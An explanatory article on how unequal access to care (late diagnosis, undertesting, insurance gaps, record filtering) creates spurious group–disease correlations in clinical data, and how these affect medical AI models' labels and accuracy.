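# How unequal access to healthcare creates spurious correlations in medical AI

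## What clinical data record and when a correlation in them is spurious

Medical AI models use data collected by hospitals, clinics and screening programmes during care to estimate things about a patient, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Access to care, meaning how easily and how early a person gets screening, a referral, tests and treatment, differs between rich and poor areas, between insured and uninsured patients, and between ethnic groups. Members of an underserved group, which has worse access than the group it is compared with, often appear in the records late and with advanced disease, or leave few records at all. A model trained on these records can learn to use the link between the group and advanced disease as if it were a medical fact. It then makes errors in a hospital or country where access follows a different pattern.

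### How a patient enters the data

*Diagnostic routes and time intervals for patients with colorectal cancer*, a comparison of ten jurisdictions, uses five dates to trace a patient's path to treatment: the day the patient notices a first symptom, the first visit to a doctor, the referral to a specialist, the diagnosis and the start of treatment. Medical records usually begin at the first visit, so severity at first record (how advanced the disease is when it first appears in the data) depends partly on how long the patient waited before that visit.

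*The patient, diagnostic, and treatment intervals in adult patients with cancer* (Petrova, Špacírová et al., 2022) pooled 410 articles from 68 countries to measure how long cancer patients wait for a first visit, a diagnosis and treatment. In high-income countries, the median time from first symptom to first visit was generally no more than a month. In lower-income countries, it was 1.5 to 4 times longer for almost every type of cancer. Likely reasons include cost, distance, stigma and a lack of diagnostic tests. The true gap may be wider, because these studies leave out people who die without a diagnosis.

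Screening starts earlier, with an invitation to people who have no symptoms. In *Implementation of the NHS England Lung Cancer Screening Programme over 5 years*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) report that about 7.7 million people aged 55 to 74 who had ever smoked were eligible. By March 2025, the programme had invited 2.5 million of them, 1.2 million had attended a first health check, and 528,686 had gone on to a scan, which found most of the 7,193 cancers. Much of the drop before the scan is deliberate, since the programme scans only people at high risk. But people in deprived areas were also less likely to attend the check. At the first sites, 41.6% of eligible people in the least deprived fifth of areas attended, compared with 33.2% in the most deprived fifth.

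Data from the same programme show that even the label for a patient's group can depend on access. Ethnicity was missing for 32.6% of eligible people at the first sites, and it was recorded more often for people who got further through the programme. The published counts imply, by subtraction, an attendance rate of about 7% among people of unknown ethnicity, compared with 37% overall. Comparing ethnic groups in these data therefore means comparing people who already had a fair amount of contact with the health service.

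Referral depends on the rules and equipment where the patient lives. *Variation in suspected cancer referral pathways in primary care* reports that family doctors could order blood and urine tests directly in every jurisdiction it covers, but their direct access to scans and endoscopy varied substantially between and within jurisdictions. *Variation in Direct Access to Tests to Investigate Cancer* (Nicholson, Oke and colleagues, 2016), an earlier survey of 533 English general practitioners, found near-universal direct access to X-rays, but only 54% could directly order a test for hidden blood in the stool. Patients who miss the referral route may first appear in an emergency department. *Routes to Diagnosis in Lung Cancer* reports that the share of lung cancer patients in England who first appear this way varies by socio-demographic group.

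Once a patient is in the system, a test result exists only if somebody ordered the test. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, the presence of an order was associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests in a further comparison, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Doctors order tests when they are worried about a patient, so an order reflects both their judgement and the fact that the patient was there to be seen.

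A diagnosis code is the standard entry that marks a patient as having a disease, but a patient without one may still have the disease. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* raises the possibility that such a patient received care elsewhere. This is a particular problem in the United States, where most record systems miss care outside their own network. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* names unequal access as one thing that makes these gaps in US records worse. Petrova and colleagues also cite evidence that a four-week delay in treatment is associated with higher mortality in seven cancers, so a model that predicts survival partly predicts how quickly each patient got treatment.

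Researchers then remove more people when they build the dataset, many by keeping only patients with "complete" records, such as at least one diagnosis or several years of follow-up. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 such filters on four databases. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, requiring six years of follow-up left 18% of the roughly four million patients in the database. Sixteen of the 19 filters removed significantly more Black patients than white patients. The pattern was weaker in All of Us, a national research programme that deliberately recruits underrepresented groups.

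### How a model learns from the data, and how researchers score it

Most of the models discussed here are trained by supervised learning. The developer collects many examples, each with an input (a scan, or a list of test results) and a label (cancer or no cancer). A training algorithm then adjusts the model step by step to bring its outputs closer to the labels. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody observes the disease itself, so developers use a proxy, such as a confirmed diagnosis, as the label.

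Nothing in this procedure specifies which patterns the model should use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, note that infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of examples perfectly, and the developer has limited control over which one the algorithm reaches. Their medical example is a pneumonia detector that other researchers trained on chest X-rays from three hospitals. It learned to detect the small metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image. Both the marker's position and the frequency of pneumonia differed by hospital.

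A trained model usually gives each patient a score, and the user picks a decision threshold above which the patient counts as flagged. Take an invented group of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score above threshold) | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags, here 80/100 or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags, here 90/900 or 10%. A lower threshold raises both. The model might then flag 90 of the 100 diseased patients and 180 of the 900 healthy ones.

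The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The table's patients form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean the diseased patient has the higher score in 81,000 of them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to 32 such measures, treats discrimination (how well the scores separate the sick from the healthy) and classification (how well the flags do at a chosen threshold) as separate domains. The distinction matters when comparing groups. Suppose a model gives everyone in one group a score 0.1 too low. The ranking within the group stays the same, and so does its AUC. But if all groups share one threshold, the model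 flags fewer of that group's sick members.

All of these figures are calculated as if the labels were true. If a sick patient never got a diagnosis, a correct flag counts as a false positive.

### The test for a spurious correlation

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other, as when chance or a third factor produces the link. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang found a causal definition in 12 of the 287 papers they read on the subject. The most common definition, in 126 papers, was that a correlation is spurious if it fails to hold in new data. They object that researchers rarely specify which new data, and since every correlation fails in some data, the definition is meaningless unless they do.

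When studying unequal access, a correlation between a group and a disease is spurious if it would disappear with equal access to care and unchanged biology. This test is a narrower version of a rule of thumb from Jones and colleagues, who suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which doctors will use the model and considering whether the causal path behind the correlation would still exist there.

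Let G be the group and Y a recorded fact, such as late-stage cancer at diagnosis. G and Y are correlated in the data if P(Y | G = 1) differs from P(Y | G = 0). The spurious part of that difference is the part that would disappear if the same people had the same level of access to healthcare in both groups. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other have late-stage disease, and equal access would bring the figures to 35% and 30%, then 15 of the 20 percentage points are spurious. Many correlations in real data are probably partly spurious in this way.

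This definition differs from the statistician's. Poor access causes late diagnosis, so each link from group to access to stage at diagnosis is causal. But the correlation between group and stage is unsafe for a model to rely on, because a new clinic or a change in insurance rules can break it.

The link between age and Alzheimer's disease passes the test. The best evidence comes from people whom researchers did not find through a clinic. *Prevalence of Alzheimer’s disease pathology in the community* (Aarsland, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) measured a blood marker of the disease in 11,486 people from a Norwegian population study. The estimated share with Alzheimer's pathology was under 8% at ages 58 to 69.9 and 65.2% above age 90. In a smaller cohort, described in *Prevalence of high‐risk plasma p‐tau217 levels and 5‐year transition of risk status*, high-risk levels of the marker also became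 more common with age, affecting 3.6% of people at 70 to 72 and 7.0% at 75 to 77. Only about half of those invited in the Norwegian over-70 group took part, but it is hard to see how selection could produce a rise as large as the one in that study. The size of a real correlation can still depend on who is in the sample. An earlier review, which drew on more selected groups, estimated that about 22% of people aged 70 to 74 had symptom-free Alzheimer's, compared with under 8% in the Norwegian study.

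The correlation between a patient's location and the stage of disease at the scan is spurious if it would disappear once every location had the same referral policy. Jones and colleagues describe two places with different referral policies for ultrasound. Doctors in one send patients for a scan early in the disease, and doctors in the other send them late. The same disease therefore looks different in the images from each place, and a model can learn to identify the location from traces that the local scanner leaves in the image. The example is hypothetical and includes no measurements. It illustrates a disparity in how a disease looks, one of three kinds that a dataset can contain. The other two are disparities in how common a disease is and how people label it.

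Before England's lung cancer screening programme began, the most deprived fifth of areas had the lowest share of lung cancers diagnosed early, at stage 1 or 2. Lee and colleagues report that this fifth now has the highest share. A model trained on the older data would have linked deprivation to late-stage disease, but that correlation reversed within about five years, too quickly for a change in biology to explain. The before-and-after comparison spans the pandemic, and access did not simply become equal, since about 44% of the eligible people at the first sites lived in the most deprived fifth of areas and 6% in the least deprived. The reversal is still good evidence that the original correlation depended on access.

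A correlation that passes the test need not be genetic. In the Norwegian study, Alzheimer's pathology was more common among people with less education. Because the researchers tested a population sample, differences in who gets a diagnosis cannot easily explain this. Smoking, obesity and other factors they did not measure might. Equal access to doctors would probably not remove such a difference quickly, and a model could have good reason to use it.

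### The spectrum effect

Access to care also changes a model's measured accuracy. A model that finds large tumours easily but often misses small ones will have high sensitivity in a hospital where most tumours are large. This is an example of the spectrum effect, in which a test's measured accuracy changes with the mix of mild and severe cases in the study. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in 1978, when they observed that studies with too narrow a range of sick and healthy people can misrepresent how a diagnostic test performs in practice.

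*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the spectrum effect with a pregnancy test. The test would look better at an antenatal clinic, where women are either plainly pregnant or accompanying a friend, than in the wider community, where some women are only days or weeks pregnant. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without them.

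Many authors use the term "spectrum bias" for the variation in a test's performance between groups of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because this variation is inherent in how tests perform. Pavlou and colleagues keep the older term but report an argument for the newer one, that a test's measured performance is correct for the kind of patients who took it. The error comes from applying that figure to different patients. Pavlou and colleagues name local referral practices as one thing that narrows the range of patients tested. Unequal access can also affect that range. If one group reaches the scanner late, its cases are on average more severe, and a model may look more accurate in that group only because of this.

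### What race and ethnicity stand for

Many studies of these problems compare patients by race or ethnicity because health systems record those categories. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) notes that the US government's standard calls them a social-political construct with no anthropological or scientific basis. Researchers often use them as proxies for something they could measure directly, which in this context is frequently access to care.

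Insurance, distance to a clinic and income are closer to the mechanism than race is. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, a review of sources of bias, reports that among children and adolescents with cancer, minority patients are more likely than white patients to have advanced disease at diagnosis, and that insurance coverage can account for the disparity. A dataset that recorded race but not insurance would show the disparity without this explanation. However, leaving race out altogether would make the effects of discrimination impossible to see, and the National Academies advise against simply ignoring race.

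Some racial differences in clinical data come from skin colour rather than access to care. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, are less accurate on dark skin, and in one US study they missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Equal access to hospitals would not correct these readings.

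## How late diagnosis ties a group to severe disease

How advanced a cancer is at diagnosis depends on how fast it grows and how soon somebody finds it. Access to care mainly affects how soon it is found. The same applies to other diseases that worsen before diagnosis, such as glaucoma and heart failure.

### Two groups with identical biology

Suppose the same cancer grows in the same way in two hypothetical groups, A and B. Doctors find each case through screening or because the patient develops symptoms. In both groups, 10% of screen-detected cases and 60% of symptom-detected cases are advanced. Screening finds 70% of the cases in group A, which is well served, but only 20% in group B.

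| Per 100 cases | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by screening | 70 | 20 |
| Advanced among these (10%) | 7 | 2 |
| Found through symptoms | 30 | 80 |
| Advanced among these (60%) | 18 | 48 |
| Advanced in total | 25 | 50 |

Advanced disease makes up 25% of A's cases and 50% of B's. If screening finds a share s of a group's cases, the advanced share is 0.10s + 0.60(1 − s). The gap between the groups is the difference in their screening shares multiplied by the difference in advanced share between the two routes to diagnosis, or (0.70 − 0.20) × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.25. If the screening shares were equal, the gap would be zero, so all 25 percentage points are spurious.

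Slow referral can add to this. If B's patients with symptoms also waited longer for a diagnosis, and 70% of them had advanced disease as a result, B's total would rise to 58%.

Many studies report such gaps as odds ratios. The odds of advanced disease are the advanced cases divided by the rest, which gives 25/75 for A and 50/50 for B. The odds ratio is therefore 3, although the share of advanced cases is only twice as high in B as in A.

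Real figures for colorectal cancer show the same pattern but are less extreme than the example. *Routes to Diagnosis and Stage at Diagnosis of Colorectal Cancer* (Toquero, Thiagarajah Naidu and colleagues, 2026) compared 974 patients aged 50 or over in North Wales. Of the cancers found by screening, 37.8% were at stage 3 or 4, compared with 60.3% of those found from symptoms without a positive stool test and 60.7% of those found in an emergency. Using 37.8% and 60.3% in the example would give about 45% for A and 56% for B, a gap of 11 points. The screening shares in the example are also unusually far apart. *Diagnostic routes and time intervals for patients with colorectal cancer* reported that the share of cases found by screening ranged from 6.3% in Norway, which had only local trials at the time, to 31.4% in the Canadian province of Manitoba.

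The routes differ in more than the timing of diagnosis. In Wales, the screened patients were on average almost ten years younger than the others. Screening also tends to catch slow-growing tumours, because these stay detectable for longer before they cause symptoms. More screening for group B would therefore probably close less of a real gap than the formula implies.

### Where the delays arise

Screening only helps people who attend, and people in deprived parts of England were less likely to attend a lung health check. Detecting glaucoma also often depends on people attending eye tests, because the disease causes few symptoms at first. Rathore, Shweikh and colleagues (2023) note in *Measures of multiple deprivation and visual field loss in glaucoma clinics* that most glaucoma referrals to English hospitals come from high-street optometrists who notice signs of the disease during an eye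 test. Somebody who skips eye tests may not reach a clinic until they have lost a good deal of vision.

Once a patient has symptoms, referral rules affect how long the diagnosis takes. In the ten-jurisdiction comparison of colorectal cancer, family doctors made urgent cancer referrals for 37.8% of patients with symptoms in Ontario and 69.3% in Wales. *Transforming post pandemic cancer services* reports that urgent referrals accounted for 41% of UK cancer diagnoses in 2009/10 and over 54% in 2021/22, while the share of patients who first came in as emergencies fell from 24% to 19% between 2006 and 2016. But about half of people with cancer have vague symptoms that do not easily fit the referral criteria.

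The evidence on distance is weaker. Rathore and colleagues cite a mapping study in northern England that supports a link between late glaucoma diagnosis and limited access to optometrists in poorer areas, but they also cite work from Northern Ireland that found no link between low income and delayed access to eye care. *Healthcare System Drivers of Prostate Cancer Disparities* links living in a rural area to 14% higher prostate cancer mortality in the United States, but mortality also depends on treatment.

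An abnormal screening result leads to an early diagnosis only if somebody follows it up. For prostate cancer, a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in a blood test is usually followed by a biopsy. *Survival of African American and Non-Hispanic White Men With Prostate Cancer* (Riviere, Luterstein and colleagues, 2020) measured the time from a raised PSA to a biopsy in the health system run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which gives eligible veterans relatively equal access to care. The wait was long for both groups, at 1.43 years for Black men and 1.57 years for white men, and the difference could be due to chance.

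### Extra mild cases in the well-served group

Screening also widens the gap by adding mild cases to the well-served group. Some of these are overdiagnosed, meaning the tumour would never have caused symptoms or death. Suppose all 100 cases in group A would eventually have caused symptoms, and screening finds 20 more that never would, all at an early stage. A's advanced share falls from 25 in 100 to 25 in 120, or 21%, although the number of people with advanced cancer is the same. Group A also now has 20% more recorded cancer.

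Something like this probably happens in rich parts of the United States. H. Gilbert Welch and a colleague analyzed breast, prostate and thyroid cancer and melanoma, according to HealthDay. High-income counties had far higher diagnosis rates for these cancers than low-income counties, but the combined death rate was similar. According to AJMC's *Cancer Overdiagnosis Possible in High Income US Counties*, the analysis included only white residents, so differences between ethnic groups cannot explain the result. Better treatment in rich counties could explain part of it, by keeping deaths down even if cancer is more common there.

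The Korean study *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* tried to rule out other explanations for the link between income and thyroid cancer. It used lung cancer and stroke as comparisons because doctors seldom overdiagnose either. Both were more common and more deadly among people with low incomes, a different pattern from thyroid cancer, so a general difference in health between rich and poor is less likely to explain the thyroid result.

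More screening does not always mean more recorded cancer. *Poverty and Cancer Disparities in Ohio* reports almost the same overall cancer rate in the state's poorest and richest counties (464.0 and 461.3 cases per 100,000 people). The richest counties had more melanoma and more breast, prostate and thyroid cancer, while the poorest had more lung, colorectal and cervical cancer, with a cervical rate 1.8 times as high. Screening for cervical and colorectal cancer can find growths that doctors remove before they turn into cancer, so good access may reduce the number of cases as well as their severity.

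Changes in screening policy can alter the mix of cases within a few years. In 2012 a US advisory panel recommended against routine PSA screening. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Prostate Cancer Epidemiology Across Disease States* (Stock, Burns and colleagues, 2024) reports that among veterans, new cases of prostate cancer that had not spread fell from 390 to 261 per 100,000 person-years between 2012 and 2016. Cases of metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body, rose from 40 in 2012 to 59 in 2019. Better scans may explain some of that rise, and the count includes cancers that spread after an earlier diagnosis.

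### Vision loss at the first glaucoma visit

Glaucoma gradually destroys parts of the visual field, the area a person can see without moving their eyes. Rathore and colleagues compared the damage in 44,956 patients near the time they entered one of five English hospital clinics. They called the loss advanced if the worse eye scored below −12 decibels on a standard test that compares a patient's sight with healthy vision. In the most deprived tenth of areas, 18% of patients had advanced loss, compared with 11% in the least deprived tenth, although the median age of the two groups was almost identical.

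The researchers also followed 15,094 of these patients, typically for about seven years. If deprived patients had a more aggressive form of the disease, their vision should have kept worsening faster. The median loss was 0.16 decibels a year in the most deprived tenth and 0.18 in the least deprived. Rapid loss was somewhat more common among the most deprived, at 13% against 9%, but neither group differed reliably from the middle of the range. This points, though not conclusively, to deprived patients arriving later rather than their disease progressing faster. Treatment could hide a difference in how fast the disease naturally progresses, and the follow-up excluded people with fewer than six visits.

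A US study offers stronger evidence that biology explains part of the difference. Mount Sinai's *Black Patients Found Six Times More Likely to Have Advanced Vision Loss* (2022) describes an analysis of nearly 210,000 nurses and other health professionals, none of whom had glaucoma at the start. Researchers examined the earliest record of vision loss in the 1,946 people who developed glaucoma. Compared with white participants, Black participants had nearly twice the risk of glaucoma with early vision loss and six times the risk of glaucoma with advanced loss (one caption gives five times). The researchers adjusted for socioeconomic status and how often people had eye exams.

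Louis Pasquale, the senior author, suspects that glaucoma starts 10 to 20 years earlier in Black patients. If so, equally frequent exams from the same age would still find more advanced disease in them, and part of the gap would remain even with equal access. But Black people made up only 1.3% of the participants, so the sixfold figure probably depends on very few cases. The number of eye exams also does not show how good they were or what happened after a suspicious result.

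Differences in care can continue after diagnosis. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Big data research shows Black and Hispanic patients 30% more likely to* (2023) reports that, among 996,297 US glaucoma patients, Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than white patients to have outpatient eye exams and the scans that doctors use to monitor the disease. They were also about 30% more likely to develop poor vision. Black patients had worse vision outcomes even outside the low-income group. *Visual Field Testing Frequency and Associations in Children With Glaucoma* also found that Black children were tested less often, but it covered only 61 children. In the English follow-up group, by contrast, patients from the most deprived areas had a median of eight tests, and those from the least deprived areas had a median of seven.

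### Insurance and cancer stage

In the United States, cost can delay every step from screening to biopsy. *Cancer stage at diagnosis* (Flanary, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared 18,440 patients in the military health system, which provides free or nearly free care to service members, retirees and their families, with 831,959 patients from the general population. The table shows the share of patients with stage 3 or 4 disease, calculated from the published counts. "Insured" means private insurance, or Medicare (the public programme mainly for people over 65) with a private plan or supplement. Medicaid is the public programme for people on low incomes.

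| Cancer | Military | Insured | Medicaid | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 16% | 15% | 28% | 33% |
| Prostate | 12% | 15% | 21% | 25% |
| Colon | 49% | 48% | 55% | 61% |

After adjustment for age, race, tumour type and other factors, uninsured women with breast cancer had 2.55 times the odds of late-stage disease that military patients had. For breast and colon cancer, insured civilians had about the same odds as military patients, which suggests that insurance matters more here than anything particular to military life. But insured civilians with lung cancer had 1.72 times the odds of late-stage disease that military patients had.

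Insurance explains less of the gap in late-stage breast cancer between Black and white women. Among civilian patients, 24.3% of Black women and 16.8% of white women had late-stage disease, a gap of 7.5 points. In the military system, the figures were 20.5% and 15.1%, a gap of 5.4 points. The gap among insured civilians was almost the same as in the military. The military system's free care therefore removed at most a little over a quarter of the civilian gap, and these raw percentages do not account for differences in age or tumour type. For prostate cancer, Black men in the military system had a slightly lower late-stage share than white men.

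The Medicaid figures need careful interpretation because people can join the programme after they fall ill. In *Impact of Medicaid Enrollment Timing on Tumor Stage at Diagnosis and Survival*, Benavidez, Self and colleagues (2026) separated patients under 65 by when they enrolled. Compared with patients outside Medicaid, women who joined before a breast cancer diagnosis had 2.05 times the odds of late-stage disease, while those who joined in the month of diagnosis or the following year had 3.41 times the odds. The difference between early and late joiners was larger for colorectal cancer, with odds 1.43 and 3.78 times those of patients outside Medicaid. For lung cancer, people who joined before diagnosis did not have higher odds than patients outside Medicaid.

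Late enrolment is probably both a sign of poor access and a result of severe illness, since a serious diagnosis gives people a reason to enrol and sometimes makes them eligible. A patient recorded as having Medicaid may have had no insurance while the tumour was growing.

### What changed when states expanded Medicaid

In January 2014, 24 US states and the District of Columbia expanded Medicaid to cover more low-income adults. Takvorian, Oganisian and colleagues (2020) studied this expansion in *Association of Medicaid Expansion Under the Affordable Care Act With Insurance Status*, using data on 925,543 patients aged 40 to 64 with breast, colon or lung cancer. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in states that did not expand Medicaid from the change in states that did. Anything that affected both groups of states equally, such as a new scanner, should cancel out.

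The share of cancers found at stage 1 rose by 1.8 percentage points in expansion states and 1.4 points elsewhere. After adjustment, the stage 1 share rose by 0.8 points more in expansion states than elsewhere, and the stage 4 share fell by 0.5 points more. These effects are small partly because the uninsured share fell by only 0.7 points more in expansion states. The stage analysis also adjusted for insurance status, which may have removed some of the effect it was meant to detect.

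Studies of other cancers give mixed results. *Associations of Medicaid Expansion With Insurance Coverage, Stage at Diagnosis, and Treatment* reports an extra increase of 1.4 percentage points in the share of kidney cancers found at stage 1, and 4.6 points among low-income patients. It found no change for bladder or prostate cancer. *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Patients with Cancer*, a review, lists several other cancers that were diagnosed early more often after expansion, including melanoma and pancreatic cancer. *Statewide Medicaid Expansion and Survival in Resectable Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer* found no clear shift towards earlier diagnosis.

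Medicaid expansion's apparent success in narrowing a racial gap in prostate cancer diagnosis depends on how the gap is measured. *Association Between Medicaid Expansion and Insurance Status, Risk Group, Receipt, and Refusal* compares the share of prostate cancers that were low-risk at diagnosis among Black and white men. After expansion, that share fell from 26.8% to 13.7% among Black men and from about 32.8% to 17.8% among white men. The gap shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 percentage points, but it grew in relative terms, as Black men's share went from 82% of white men's to 77%.

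### Prostate cancer under equal access

The VA studies allow a more direct test because they compare the same two groups inside and outside a system with relatively equal access. *Association of Health-Care System With Prostate Cancer-Specific Mortality* (Klebaner, Courtney and colleagues, 2021) covers 311,691 men with prostate cancer in a national registry and 90,749 in the VA. In the registry, 4.5% of Black men and 3.3% of white men had metastatic disease at diagnosis, compared with 3.2% and 3.3% in the VA.

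After adjustment for age, region, marital status, year of diagnosis and neighbourhood wealth, Black men had 23% higher odds of metastatic disease in the registry and 7% higher odds in the VA. Most of the gap therefore disappeared in the VA, but the estimate there is compatible with anything from 2% lower odds to 17% higher. In the registry, men in the poorest fifth of areas also had 67% higher odds of metastatic disease than men in the richest fifth, while the VA data showed no clear link with local income or education.

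In the registry, Black men had more metastatic prostate cancer than white men but less cancer that had spread only nearby. Combining the two categories gives 13.7% for Black men and 15.1% for white men, which reverses the gap in metastatic disease alone. *Healthcare System Drivers of Prostate Cancer Disparities*, which uses different US records, reports stage 3 or 4 disease in 26.9% of Black men's records and 18.7% of white men's. A model trained to predict "advanced" prostate cancer could therefore learn opposite links with race, depending on the dataset and the definition of "advanced".

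Riviere and colleagues studied 60,035 men in the VA and also found no excess of advanced disease among Black men. Black men were slightly less likely than white men to have metastatic cancer (2.7% against 3.1%) and to die from prostate cancer within ten years (4.4% against 5.1%). They conclude that the data do not support the idea that prostate cancer is inherently more aggressive in Black men. Their patients overlap with those of Klebaner and colleagues, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

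Veterans also differ from other men in ways that might affect their outcomes. *Neighborhood Deprivation, Race and Ethnicity, and Prostate Cancer Outcomes* reduces this problem by comparing VA patients in Los Angeles with non-veterans from the same neighbourhoods. Racial gaps in deaths appeared only outside the VA, although the difference between the systems was not statistically clear for deaths from prostate cancer. *Equity and Cancer Survival Among Veterans Health Administration Patients*, a 2026 review of 39 studies, found that Black veterans with cancer survived at least as long as other veterans.

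The main evidence for a remaining difference comes from counting cancers among all veterans, including those without a diagnosis. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Prostate Cancer Outcomes in the Veterans Affairs* (Yamoah, Lee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7.9 million men and found that Black veterans developed prostate cancer at nearly twice the rate of white veterans and had a higher rate of metastatic disease at diagnosis. Stock and colleagues likewise found at least double the rate among 6.5 million veterans.

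These results are compatible with those of Klebaner and colleagues, because two groups can have the same share of metastatic cases among patients but different rates in the population. If one group has 200 prostate cancers per 100,000 men and another has 100, and 3% are metastatic in both, the first group has six metastatic cancers per 100,000 men and the second has three. In VA data, a model trained only on men with prostate cancer would learn little connection between race and metastasis, while a model trained on all veterans would learn a strong one.

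Unequal testing does not easily explain the higher rate of prostate cancer among Black veterans. Among men with similar PSA levels, Black veterans were still 29% more likely to be diagnosed with cancer, and the men diagnosed in both groups had had an average of 1.2 biopsies by then. Riviere and colleagues emphasise access but accept that biology may also affect how often the disease occurs and how early it starts.

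Access to care in the VA is not perfectly equal, though. Black men with localised cancer waited a median of 125 days for treatment, and white men 110. Among men who had surgery or radiotherapy, Black men were 11% less likely than white men to develop metastases later. Among men with no record of either treatment, some of whom were being monitored, Black men were 29% more likely to develop them. The evidence that biology contributes to the difference between Black and white men is therefore stronger for how often prostate cancer occurs than for how aggressive it is.

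## How missing tests, low spending and thin records distort the data

Late diagnosis makes disease look more severe in an underserved group's records. Poor access can also make the group look healthier than it is, because a disease that nobody tests for or treats may never be recorded. A model trained on such records can learn to associate missing care with good health.

### Untested patients who count as healthy

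Having doctors reread every chart in a large dataset would cost too much, so many developers take their labels from test results. Many then label untested patients negative, because leaving them out would produce a model that applies only to the small share of patients whom doctors test. This practice is often built into models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because their definition of sepsis depends on laboratory tests.

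Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, worked out how this choice affects a model. Their causal model has five variables, given here with slightly different letters:

- G is the patient's group.
- X stands for the covariates, meaning everything the model sees about the patient, such as age and symptoms.
- T is 1 if the patient gets the test and 0 if not. It depends on both X and G.
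- Y is 1 if the patient really has the disease and 0 if not.
- L is the label in the dataset.

If the test is always right, then L = T × Y. A sick patient who never had the test has Y = 1 but T = 0, so the label is 0, the same as for a healthy patient. The only errors in the labels are therefore false negatives.

Chang and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of inequality in testing. "Disparate censorship" means that the groups have different testing rates, or P(T = 1 | G = 0) ≠ P(T = 1 | G = 1). Undertesting means that one group gets fewer tests than another at the same risk of disease. Let r be a patient's risk, and let P₀(T | r) and P₁(T | r) be the chances that someone at that risk gets the test in group 0 and group 1. Group 1 faces undertesting if

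∫ max(0, P₀(T | r) − P₁(T | r)) dr > 0,

which means that over some range of risk, its members are less likely to get the test.

Comparing testing rates alone cannot show whether a group gets too few tests. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and doctors test 200 people in each, all of them at high risk. If A has 200 high-risk members and B has 400, the testing rates are equal, but half of B's high-risk members go untested. Now suppose A has 200 high-risk members, B has 100, and doctors test all of them and no one else. The testing rates are 20% and 10%, but neither group is undertested.

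Undertesting biases the data when it leaves one group with a larger share of missed cases. It doesn't make the labels wrong if everyone who goes untested is healthy.

### When undertesting makes a model worse for one group

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with a disease. If tests find 90 of the cases in one group and 60 in the other, the dataset will show a prevalence of 9% in the first and 6% in the second. This difference is spurious, because the true prevalence is 10% in both.

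A model can reproduce this difference only if its inputs allow it to distinguish the groups. If the inputs have the same distribution in both groups and the same relationship to the disease, the model will give both groups an average risk of 7.5%, which is too low, but equally so for both. Chang and colleagues show that in this situation even severe undertesting produces no gap in the model's performance between the groups. They consider this situation unlikely in practice, because the inputs usually include something that differs between groups, even when the developer leaves out group membership.

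They measure the performance gap using the difference between the two groups' AUCs and using the cross-AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a random sick patient from one group above a random healthy patient from the other. This probability should be the same whichever group the sick patient comes from. If it isn't, one group's sick patients are more likely than the other's to be placed behind healthy patients from the opposite group in a queue for treatment.

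Certain risk factors are often more common in one group than in another, even when patients with the same readings face the same risk in both. Chang and colleagues proved that in this case, under certain assumptions, undertesting one group can cause a gap only if that group has the higher average risk.

The reason is clearest among patients who all have the disease. Suppose the higher-risk group makes up half of the patients with moderate signs and 80% of those with strong signs. Suppose also that doctors test everyone in one group but only 5% of the other. The table shows how many cases per 100 patients reach the dataset.

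| Group with too few tests | Moderate signs | Strong signs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk group | 50 + 2.5 = 52.5 | 80 + 1 = 81 |
| Higher-risk group | 50 + 2.5 = 52.5 | 20 + 4 = 24 |

When the higher-risk group gets fewer tests, recorded cases become less common as signs of disease get stronger. A model may then give low scores to some of the sickest patients, most of whom belong to that group. If the lower-risk group gets fewer tests instead, recorded cases still become more common as the signs get stronger, so a model can learn to rank patients correctly by risk.

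In other cases, the same covariates mean different things in different groups. Women having a heart attack, for example, may have different symptoms from men. Chang and colleagues proved that a model that knows each patient's group can still avoid a gap in these cases if doctors rank patients within each group correctly by risk. Doctors can test too few patients without creating a gap, as long as they test those most likely to be ill. If they instead judge women by the symptoms typical of men, they will miss women at high risk as well as women at low risk, and a gap can appear.

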